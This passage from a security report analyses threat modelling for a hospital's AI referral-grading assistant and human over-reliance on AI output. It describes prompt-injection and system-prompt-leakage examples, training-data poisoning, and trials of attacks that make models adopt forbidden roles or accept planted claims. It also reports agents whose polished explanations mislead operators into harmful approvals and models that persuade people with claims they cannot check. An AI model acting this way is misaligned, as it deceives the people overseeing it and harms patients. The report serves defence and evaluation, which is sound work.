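Another way to measure coverage is to use software whose flaws are already known. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two deliberately insecure applications. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven known flaws in the test set, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with an AI customer-support feature, has 63. The researchers compared Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool with ThreMoLIA, the tool for keeping threat models current, which now runs on GPT-5.

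| Tool | AzureGoat | VulnBank |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, simplest version | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, two runs combined, with extra documents | Not needed | 58 of 63 |

The best version of ThreMoLIA covered all ten of VulnBank's AI flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered none. But these ten account for less than half of the 23-flaw difference between the two tools. The rest comes from ordinary flaws, such as weaknesses in sign-in and access controls, which STRIDE has categories for. So the hospital shouldn't assume that a STRIDE tool has found everything STRIDE could describe, even in software without AI.

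ThreMoLIA's lead is probably real, but the scoring favours it. Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and they didn't deduct points for irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every possible threat would have scored 100%. GPT-5 may also have seen the two applications in its training data. The researchers changed the applications' names, but a model might still recognise the designs.

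Results for other tools based on language models are less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six such tools with the work of human analysts. The tools did poorly overall, especially on threats that take expertise to find. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable.

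### Overlooked threats and threats a method can't express

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in STRIDE's threat trees, so the threats their students missed were ones the method could express. The nurse's acceptance of a wrong grade isn't in those trees, so even a team with perfect recall wouldn't have found it. A second team using the same checklist might catch threats the first overlooked, but the checklist wouldn't prompt either team to consider the nurse's judgement.

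The five blank categories in the OWASP comparison are harder to interpret, because the researchers could have overlooked a threat or matched it too strictly. One could check by looking for a hospital example of each and seeing whether it fits a category in plain STRIDE.

| Blank category | Example at the hospital | Nearest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | The company that runs the model unknowingly installs a corrupted version | Tampering |
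| Improper output handling | Booking runs a command that appears in the model's summary | Elevation of privilege |
| Excessive agency | Booking accepts urgent grades without the nurse | Elevation of privilege |
| System prompt leakage | A letter gets the model to repeat the hospital's instructions | Information disclosure |
| Misinformation | The model leaves a warning sign out of its summary | None, unless somebody attacked it |

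On this reading, STRIDE can express four of the five threats, but a team might still miss them. The hospital's diagram has no data flow for new versions of the model, so the chart doesn't prompt anyone to ask about a corrupted version. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues make a similar complaint about their three methods, none of which had symbols or catalogue entries for AI components from outside suppliers. Adding the supplier to the diagram would fix this without a new checklist.

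Hernan and colleagues warned that a component-by-component search can also miss threats that arise only when components are combined. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports the same limitation in its analysis of a test system for monitoring power grids. *TRACE* adds that the categories don't record who did something or whether they had permission. The hospital would need both facts to distinguish a routine guideline update from a malicious one.

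Misinformation is the only gap that a better diagram wouldn't fill. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose that future methods trace where a model's mistakes can go (at the hospital, to the nurse), who is responsible for checking them and where over-reliance becomes dangerous.

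## Decision quality as something to protect

When the hospital's model leaves out a warning sign, the patient is harmed only if the nurse then makes the wrong decision. To cover this case, a threat model needs an account of what a good decision is, and decision analysis provides one. Ronald Howard, an engineering professor at Stanford, helped found the field in 1964 and gave it its name. He held that a decision cannot be judged by its outcome, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*. Decision quality is how good a decision is, given what people could have known when they made it.

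### Six elements of a decision

Howard started with three things that every decision rests on: what we want, what we can do and what we know. Strategic Decisions Group's *The Clarity Test* compares them to the legs of a stool. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) adds the frame, the reasoning and a commitment to act, which makes six. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

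| Element | What it covers | At the hospital | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | What needs deciding | How soon should we see this patient? | With a grade already on the screen, the question becomes "Is this grade acceptable?" |
| Alternatives | What the nurse can do | Grade the letter, or ring the practice first | The only buttons are "confirm" and "change" |
| Information | What the nurse knows and believes | Everything relevant in the letter | The summary omits a warning sign |
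| Values | What the hospital wants | Missing an urgent patient is far worse than seeing a routine one early | Managers reward nurses only for speed |
| Reasoning | How the nurse gets from these to a choice | Compare the symptoms with the guideline | The nurse looks for reasons to agree with the model |
| Commitment | Whether anybody acts on the choice | Booking makes the appointment | A changed grade waits in a queue that nobody checks |

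Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) likens the six requirements to a chain and rates the decision no higher than its weakest link. The comparison can't be exact, because a poor frame and poor information have no common unit, but it is a good warning against improving whatever is easiest to improve. A clearer explanation of the model's grade won't help much if the summary leaves out the symptom that mattered.

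A perfect score doesn't require endless effort either. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) defines 100% as the point where further improvement would not be worth the extra effort. A nurse who reads only the summary because forty more letters are waiting may be using the time sensibly. But the hospital's decision about the patient could still be poor, because the warning sign was in a letter it already had. Threat modellers should therefore judge the decision by what the hospital could have known, and include workload among the possible causes of a bad one.

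### Good outcomes, correct output and intact data

It is easy to mistake three other things for decision quality.

A good outcome can follow a poor decision. Suppose a nurse confirms "routine" without reading anything, and the patient turns out to have a harmless cough. The outcome was good only by luck, and the next patient may have something serious. A bad outcome can also follow a good decision. A nurse may read the whole letter, find no warning sign and correctly grade it as routine, yet the patient later turns out to have cancer.

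Correct model output doesn't guarantee a good decision. The model might rightly propose "urgent", but a nurse who has seen three false alarms that morning might change the grade to "routine".

Data integrity also differs from decision quality. A model can omit a warning sign even when the data are intact. Someone could also reword a guideline in the hospital's index and cause a wrong proposal, but if an alert nurse corrects it, the hospital still makes a good decision even though its index has been corrupted.

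### Measuring accuracy

Nobody can read decision quality off a meter, but a hospital can measure decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. When there are only two options, such as "urgent" and "routine", three numbers determine it:

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

Here *p* is the share of the AI's proposals that are right. Under-reliance, *u*, is the share of right proposals that the nurse rejects, and over-reliance, *o*, is the share of wrong proposals that the nurse accepts. The first term is the share of all proposals that are right and accepted. The second is the share that are wrong and rejected, which gives the right answer because only one other option exists. With three grades, the nurse could reject one wrong grade and pick the other, so the second term would be too high.

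Suppose the model's proposals are right 90% of the time, and nurses reject 5% of the right ones and accept 60% of the wrong ones. The table shows how these invented figures change if an attacker corrupts the model, if a new screen makes "confirm" much easier to click than "change", or if both happen.

| Situation | *p* | *u* | *o* | Accuracy | Wrong decisions per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
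| Normal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.895 | 105 |
| Attack on the model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 325 |
| New screen | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.865 | 135 |
| Attack and new screen | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 475 |

In normal conditions, the nurses slightly reduce accuracy from the model's own 0.90, because in every thousand letters they correct 40 wrong proposals but overturn 45 right ones. They would improve accuracy only if *o* fell below 0.55. The new screen adds another 30 wrong decisions, even though nobody has compromised any component.

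During the attack, however, the nurses correct 200 wrong proposals and overturn only 25 right ones, which raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.675. The new screen removes most of that benefit. It lowers accuracy by three percentage points on an ordinary day and 15 during an attack, so a hospital that tested the screen only on ordinary days would greatly underestimate the risk. The calculation assumes that nurses behave the same way when half the proposals are wrong. They might well notice that many errors, but they would be less likely to notice an attack that affected only letters about one symptom.

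### Why errors need weights

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 letters are urgent. A program that graded every letter "routine" would miss every urgent patient but still be right 90% of the time, which is more often than the nurses and the model together.

The hospital should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately and weight them:

harm = (weight of a miss × misses) + (weight of a false alarm × false alarms)

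If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a team with five misses and 100 false alarms scores 5 × 20 + 100 = 200, while a team with 60 misses and 45 false alarms scores 60 × 20 + 45 = 1,245, although both made 105 mistakes. The weight of 20 reflects what the hospital values, so doctors and managers should choose it before they see which team does better. The hospital also needs separate values of *p*, *u* and *o* for urgent and routine letters, because nurses may be much quicker to accept a wrong "routine" than a wrong "urgent".

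To measure any of this, the hospital needs correct grades for comparison. Two consultants could grade a sample of past letters without seeing the model's proposal or the nurse's decision. They should work from the letter, not the patient's later diagnosis, or the hospital would be measuring outcomes again.

The sample has to be fairly large, because over-reliance can be measured only on the wrong proposals. In 200 letters, a model that is right 90% of the time would make about 20 wrong proposals. If nurses had accepted 12 of them, the 95% interval for *o* would run from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to show whether they help. With 1,000 letters and 60 of the 100 wrong proposals accepted, it would run from about 50% to 69%. Even then, accuracy would be a poor measure of the frame or the alternatives, since the consultants would be choosing between the same two grades.

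### Do people decide better with AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores spread. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as grading does.

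The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
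| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A review is either fake or genuine, so the accuracy formula applies. For every 100 reviews, people overturned four more right AI answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the pattern.

The comparison also puts the combination at a disadvantage. Luck partly determines whether the person or the AI does better alone in a given experiment, so using the better result as the baseline makes the baseline slightly too high. A hospital that must have a person approve each grade can't choose "AI alone", so the comparison with unaided nurses is more relevant to it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this comparison makes sense where legal, ethical or safety constraints rule out full automation.

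These experiments are now dated, since the newest appeared in mid-2023. If models have since improved faster than the people who use them, there will now be more tasks where involving a person makes the results worse.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included any feedback. Results tended to be better in those ten, but the evidence is tentative, and the 95% intervals with and without feedback both include zero.

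The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), but that figure comes from only 24 of the 370 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Their data fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The hospital should worry about the firmer result, that explanations without feedback go with worse decisions, because its nurses grade thousands of letters but may never hear what happened to the patients they marked as routine.

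Berger and colleagues also point out that combining human and AI judgements reliably works well when researchers collect them separately and merge them statistically. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) applies this idea to predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task at which language models surpass people. One condition for a team to beat its better member is calibrated confidence, meaning that the person and the model are each right more often when they are more confident. To try this, the hospital would have to ask the nurse for a grade before showing the model's.

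The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials which found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Documentation improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. Three studies measured time and found no overall difference, although the interval ran from four minutes saved to five minutes lost. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. These findings give the hospital no reason to assume that a nurse using a model will do better than either alone.

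*Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (Jadad, 2025) describes a problem that the accuracy formula leaves out. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a person's first impression can shape the model's answer, which then seems to confirm the impression. If nurses typed their own view into the assistant before it proposed a grade, the model would be most likely to go wrong on the letters the nurses had misjudged. Jadad's test can't show how often this happens, because he was the only human participant and did not measure accuracy.

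### The argument for listing it as an asset

The argument for putting decision quality in a threat model has five premises:

1. An asset is anything of value to a stakeholder that a threat model sets out to protect.
2. The hospital and its patients value good grading decisions, and the assistant exists to support them.
3. Those decisions can get worse while every technical component keeps its security properties.
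4. The hospital can do something about many of the causes.
5. Teams look harder for threats to things on their list of assets.

If all five are true, the hospital should list the grading decisions as a business asset, with quality as the property they must keep. (Strictly speaking, quality is a property and the decisions are the asset, but "decision quality" is a convenient name for the pair.)

The first premise is a definition. The second is obviously true of a hospital, but would be less convincing for a chatbot that writes birthday poems. The new screen illustrates the third with invented numbers. The experiments support it with real data, because people with AI often did worse than the AI alone even when there was no attack. The fourth is also plausible, because the hospital controls its screens, staffing and choice of model.

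The fifth premise has the least support. The law firm's reliance on manual review suggests that people can overlook a check they haven't listed as an asset. But nobody seems to have compared how many threats teams find with and without decision quality on their asset list, so the premise is still a reasonable guess. To act on it, the hospital only has to add one line to a table.

### Integrity, adversaries and scope

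A STRIDE check for tampering would find nothing wrong with the new screen, because the hospital approved it. A security specialist might still call a wrong grade an integrity problem, because integrity means keeping information good. The word can stretch that far, much as Mauri and Damiani stretched availability. But if integrity covered everything that makes decisions good, it would be another name for decision quality, and the usual defences against tampering still wouldn't stop a nurse from accepting a wrong grade.

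Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat already included events that aren't malicious, so a threat model can cover tired nurses even though they aren't adversaries. The objection that security is about adversaries has some merit. Attackers adapt when a defence blocks them and tiredness doesn't, so the two call for different estimates, and a hospital may want its patient safety team to handle tiredness. The security and patient safety teams still need the same threat model, because an attacker can exploit the nurses' habits. Someone who floods intake with long letters leaves the nurses less time for each, and the wrong proposals they accept as a result harm patients just as much as those that a corrupted guideline causes.

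The worry about scope is more serious. Bad lighting, low pay and a poor night's sleep can all affect a decision, and a team that tried to cover everything would never finish. To limit the scope, the team could consider only decisions that use the system's output, and only causes that would noticeably change *p*, *u*, *o* or the harm an error does. A workload of forty letters per shift would qualify, but the managers' decision to buy the assistant would not, because they made it before the assistant produced any output.

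The team also needs a rule for when to stop improving, and Strategic Decisions Group's definition of 100% provides one. Suppose an extra minute per letter would reduce *o* from 0.60 to 0.50 and leave *u* unchanged. The model gets 5,000 of the year's 50,000 letters wrong, so the change would prevent 500 wrong decisions. It would take about 830 hours of nurses' time, or an hour and 40 minutes per wrong decision prevented. That is probably worth the time if many of the 500 are urgent patients, and probably not if nearly all are false alarms. The rule depends on estimates that the hospital may not have, but it gives the team a basis for rejecting improvements that aren't worth the effort.

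### Trust and autonomy in CIA+TA

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability, or CIA. In *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, independent researcher Aydin (2025) proposes two more for AI systems, trust and autonomy. Trust is justified confidence in an AI's claims when someone may be manipulating the AI. Autonomy means people keep their independent judgement when making decisions with AI. Aydin also extends the original three aims. For example, "cognitive integrity" means protecting a model's reasoning from inputs that are legitimate in form but designed to mislead it.

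This proposal comes closer to covering the nurse's case than STRIDE does, and Aydin explicitly names degraded decision quality as a result of attacks that leave the technical defences untouched. But it focuses on adversaries and largely leaves a model's ordinary mistakes to AI safety research, so the warning sign that the model omits by accident would fall mostly outside it.

Aydin tested seven weaknesses on seven AI models in 12,180 trials, with and without a defence. The effect of a defence is

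*η* = 1 − (success rate of attacks with the defence ÷ success rate without it)

A value of 1 means the defence stopped every attack, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means more attacks succeeded. The table gives the median across models.

| Weakness | Attacks that succeeded without the defence | Median *η* |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on a role that overrides the rules | 22% | 1.00 |
| Losing the important points in a flood of text | 93% | 0.67 |
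| Drifting towards a view after repeated biased input | 87% | 0.08 |
| Giving different advice because of emotional wording | 94% | 0.02 |
| Inventing references | 93% | 0.00 |
| Failing to reconcile conflicting goals | 67% | 0.00 |
| Accepting false claims planted in the context | 56% | −0.32 |

Aydin describes the defences as "mostly effective", but the medians don't support this, since only two of the seven are above 0.08. Results also varied widely between models. The best result for emotional wording was a 96% reduction, while for planted claims, instructions to verify information increased errors by 135% in the worst case. A hospital that added "check the facts carefully" to its system prompt could make its model more likely to accept a false statement in a letter. It should test such an instruction on the model it uses, and again when the supplier changes the model.

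The risk scores Aydin derives from these trials are less useful. The scale assigns 0 to the lowest of the seven weaknesses and 10 to the highest, so taking on a forbidden role gets an initial risk of 0 even though 22% of those attacks succeeded. The scores also give all seven the same impact, which leaves out most of what a hospital would want to know.

In the other test, which involved 151 people, a three-minute lesson on thinking first and verifying improved their security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points. This is encouraging for such a short lesson, but the study didn't test whether Autonomy belongs among the aims of security, and Aydin says only that the results "motivate" it. Both studies are Aydin's own. Neither shows whether a team that adds Trust and Autonomy to its threat model would find more threats or make better decisions, because the first had no people making decisions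 and the second tested a lesson.

Autonomy is also a different goal from decision quality. A nurse who ignored the assistant and graded every letter alone would have complete autonomy. If that nurse were right 85% of the time, they would make 150 wrong decisions per thousand letters, compared with 105 when nurses use the assistant as imperfectly as they do now.

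## People's reliance on AI output as a source of threats

Only two of the hospital's 59 questions apply to the nurse, because the team drew the nurse as an external entity. The chart does not prompt the team to ask whether the nurse's judgement could fail.

### Drawing the nurse as a process

The hospital employs the nurse, sets the workload and decides what appears on the screen, so it has control that a software supplier doesn't. The hospital has much less control over the hosted model, which the team drew as a process.

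If the team redraws the nurse as a process, the nurse gets all six checks and the total rises from 59 to 63. These are the four new questions, with invented examples:

| Check | What it could mean for a nurse | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An outdated training handout teaches the nurse the wrong rule about persistent coughs | Poorly, because nobody has a correct copy of the nurse's judgement to compare it with |
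| Information disclosure | The nurse talks about a patient in the canteen | Well, but it concerns privacy and not the grade |
| Denial of service | The nurse has no time to read the letters | Well |
| Elevation of privilege | The nurse downgrades a referral that only a consultant may downgrade | Well |

Asking about denial of service is enough to justify the new diagram, because it makes the team discuss workload. But a nurse with enough time, sound training and the right permissions may still accept an incorrect "routine" proposal from the AI because its last thirty proposals were fine. None of STRIDE's six categories describes this problem, unless the team stretches tampering to cover every mistaken belief.

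The STRIDE categories fit programs better than people because a program normally does what its code specifies, so a team can look for whatever might interfere. A person, such as a nurse, can make a mistake without any interference, so the team needs a separate account of what a person must have to catch an error.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four such conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They combine ideas from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight.

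| Condition | What it means | How it could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding ("epistemic access") | The reviewer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it | The screen shows the summary but not the letter |
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Booking sends out the appointment before the nurse can change the grade |
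| Self-control | The reviewer can choose any available action and carry it out | The nurse is too tired to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests due weight | The nurse cares only about clearing the queue |

On this account, a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The first three also make the reviewer morally responsible for the result. If the screen hides the letter and the summary omits the warning sign, the nurse lacks understanding and isn't morally responsible for the missed patient, but whoever designed the screen may be. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can work differently.

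The definition is hard to test. How much understanding is "enough" depends on the setting, which its authors consider an advantage, and after any missed warning sign one could easily say that the nurse must have lacked one of the conditions. The definition works better as a checklist. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats the four conditions as things to protect in a STRIDE analysis.

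To make the conditions more practical, Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder them. Time pressure can reduce both understanding and the power to intervene. Accountability can help or hinder. A nurse who expects to explain a decision may read more carefully. But if the hospital requires a written report for each changed grade but not for a confirmed one, the nurse has a reason to leave doubtful grades alone. Reviewers may also have conflicting roles, such as clearing the queue and catching the model's errors.

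The work itself can affect attention and motivation. Clicking "confirm" forty times a shift, for example, provides little stimulation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on job design. It suggests that a stimulating task and some autonomy support self-control, and that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

Another factor is automation bias, the habit of using a system's output instead of looking for information and thinking about it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people are especially prone to it when a system works well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

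This means a better model could increase over-reliance and still be an improvement. Suppose a new version raises the share of right proposals from 90% to 99%, and nurses respond by accepting 90% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. They would then accept nine wrong proposals per thousand letters, down from 60. Their habit of accepting proposals becomes dangerous if the model suddenly gets worse, for the same reason that the new screen did most harm during an attack. The hospital therefore shouldn't judge the assistant by the rate of over-reliance alone.

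### PHANTOM-B

PHANTOM-B, Shostack's checklist from July 2026, has eight items: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. It is for organisations that use language models rather than train them, and it leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats. Shostack intends the items to help teams find threats, and says teams may struggle to fit a threat they have already found into one of the eight. A hospital using the list could avoid debating whether a hidden instruction is tampering or spoofing.

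Four of the items mostly concern the software. For prompt injection, Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' expenses than to argue. A model that approves expenses without other controls might accept the claim. Training issues include deliberate poisoning and accidental bad data. He cites research suggesting that roughly 250 documents are enough to poison a model. The hospital can't change the training data, but it can consider that data when choosing a model. Missing security engineering is a catch-all for the ordinary work that teams skip when they hurry to release a product. Bias becomes a legal risk when people rely on biased output. The hospital could test for it by changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity in a letter and seeing whether the grade changes.

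The other four have more to do with the nurse. Shostack counts errors in mathematics and common sense as hallucinations, along with false statements. He stresses that a model produces its wrong answers in the same way as its right ones. The nurse therefore might not be able to tell from a summary's style that it is wrong. A false reference is easy to expose by looking it up, but a missing warning sign is harder to notice because the nurse would have to read the letter.

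Anthropomorphization means treating the model as a person. Chatbots encourage it by calling themselves "I". The nurse might assume that the assistant would hesitate over a doubtful case, as a colleague would. The hospital's developers can make the same mistake when they write "never leave out a warning sign" in the system prompt and assume the model will comply. Shostack warns that such an instruction may not affect a model as it would a person. Aydin's trials support the warning, since telling one model to verify information increased its errors.

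Non-explainability matters most when a model's output leads to a decision. If a patient asks why the hospital gave them a routine appointment, somebody must be able to answer. Shostack says that the people running the system need to explain the result, because a model prompted for its reasons will generate a plausible but invented account. If the assistant adds "no warning signs found" beneath a grade, the nurse can't take this as evidence that it checked for any.

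Shostack uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting a model's results because doing so is cheaper, quicker or a way to avoid responsibility. A person can rely too much on a model without thinking it is human. One of Shostack's students called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. Similarly, a nurse might know the guideline and still accept the grade.

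However, Shostack also uses "over-reliance" for models that act without any oversight, such as one whose code goes into a product untested. The question he suggests, what decisions the model makes and what it controls, is about this second kind. The hospital's team would reply that the model only proposes a grade, and might move on without considering the nurse. PHANTOM-B also applies only to the part of the diagram that contains the language model, so the person reading the output falls outside it. The hospital should also ask when the nurse would accept a wrong grade.

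Shostack says PHANTOM-B takes little effort to learn and use, and rates it low on detail. That seems fair for a list of eight, but he reports no test of whether teams find more threats with it. He recommends that readers try it and see.

### Microsoft and OWASP on trust

In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft asks teams to treat over-reliance, loss of trust and harm from persuasive but wrong answers as "first-class concerns" from the start of threat modelling, alongside technical failures. Its list of assets includes users' safety, their trust in the system, private data, and the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions. Microsoft claims, without giving data, that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage.

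Trust is an awkward asset because a hospital could protect nurses' trust in an AI assistant by hiding the assistant's mistakes, which would make over-reliance worse. The hospital should want nurses to trust the assistant about as much as its reliability warrants, which sometimes means reducing their trust.

Microsoft also describes three ways in which people misuse an AI system by accident:

- They overestimate its intelligence and treat its output as expert judgement. A nurse might assume that the assistant knows medicine as well as a consultant does.
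- They use its output for something its designers didn't intend. Booking staff might use the urgency grade to decide which patients can safely have their appointments postponed.
- They accept wrong or incomplete output, typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. The summary with the missing warning sign is an example.

The last of these attributes much of the problem to the design, which is useful because a hospital can change a screen more easily than it can change how its nurses behave. But Microsoft also recommends human approval as a defence for risky or irreversible actions. A team that adopts this defence should check it for over-reliance, as the law firm should have done with its manual review.

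The ninth entry in OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as using people's over-trust to manipulate them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) mapped its newer list for language-model applications to the agent list in September, so the entry was still current then.

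"Exploitation" implies that someone or something takes advantage of the trust. When a nurse accepts an accidental error, the case fits better under misinformation, a category on the list for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that category rose from ninth place to seventh in 2026, and SC Media reports that the new edition links it to poor human decisions. The hospital needs both entries because a nurse who accepts wrong grades will accept them whether they result from an attack or an accident.

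### What wrong advice does to clinicians

The clearest measurements of people's reliance on AI output come from a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

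| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large. Even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points, which suggests that the hospital can't rely on experience alone to protect its patients. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same people would have done without any. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the product was simulated and had an artificial error rate.

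Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Their accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than without AI advice. Right advice reportedly made a correct decision ten times as probable, but this must refer to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. The review also found that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, which is a good reason to put the referral letter beside the summary.

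The hospital cannot tell from either experiment how much worse a language model might be. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident text increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* provides some evidence about the effect of wrong advice from language models. Physicians received possible diagnoses from a publicly available model with no special training for the task. Less experienced physicians did significantly better with this help, while specialists didn't improve. The gains shrank markedly when the model's responses were biased, so the less experienced physicians, who benefited most from the model, also lost the most when it was wrong. Asking the model for more step-by-step reasoning didn't fix the problem.

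*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, found a sign of over-reliance in a more realistic setting than most earlier randomised studies, which had used written cases that give the physician all the facts at once. In the simulation, the AI made suggestions by voice while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their own ideas. The hospital's nurses are between these two settings, since they work from a finished letter but see the model's grade before they have formed a view.

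The best evidence against the worry about reliance comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a real referral service. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had help from the chatbot from those of physicians who didn't (F1 = 0.57, *P* = 0.81, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). The researchers also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

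The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's content. It is reassuring, but "compelling" overstates it. If the chatbot usually suggested what a physician would have written anyway, copying it would not show in the notes. The analysis also compared whole groups of notes, so it could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a mistake, and those are the cases the hospital most needs to know about.

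People can also rely too little on good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected right answers, but others may have asked the model poor questions, so the gap isn't a direct measure of under-reliance.

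### When the model is trying to persuade

The hospital's assistant has no instruction to persuade the nurse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how much language models can persuade people when instructed to. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

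In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

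For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching barely helped, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

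Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage lies in how much information it can deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

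The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers changed speed and length together and didn't assign the number of claims at random. If they are right, a long justification could make a nurse more likely to accept a grade, whether or not the justification is true. The hospital could test this by showing some nurses a short summary and others a long one, both with the same wrong grade.

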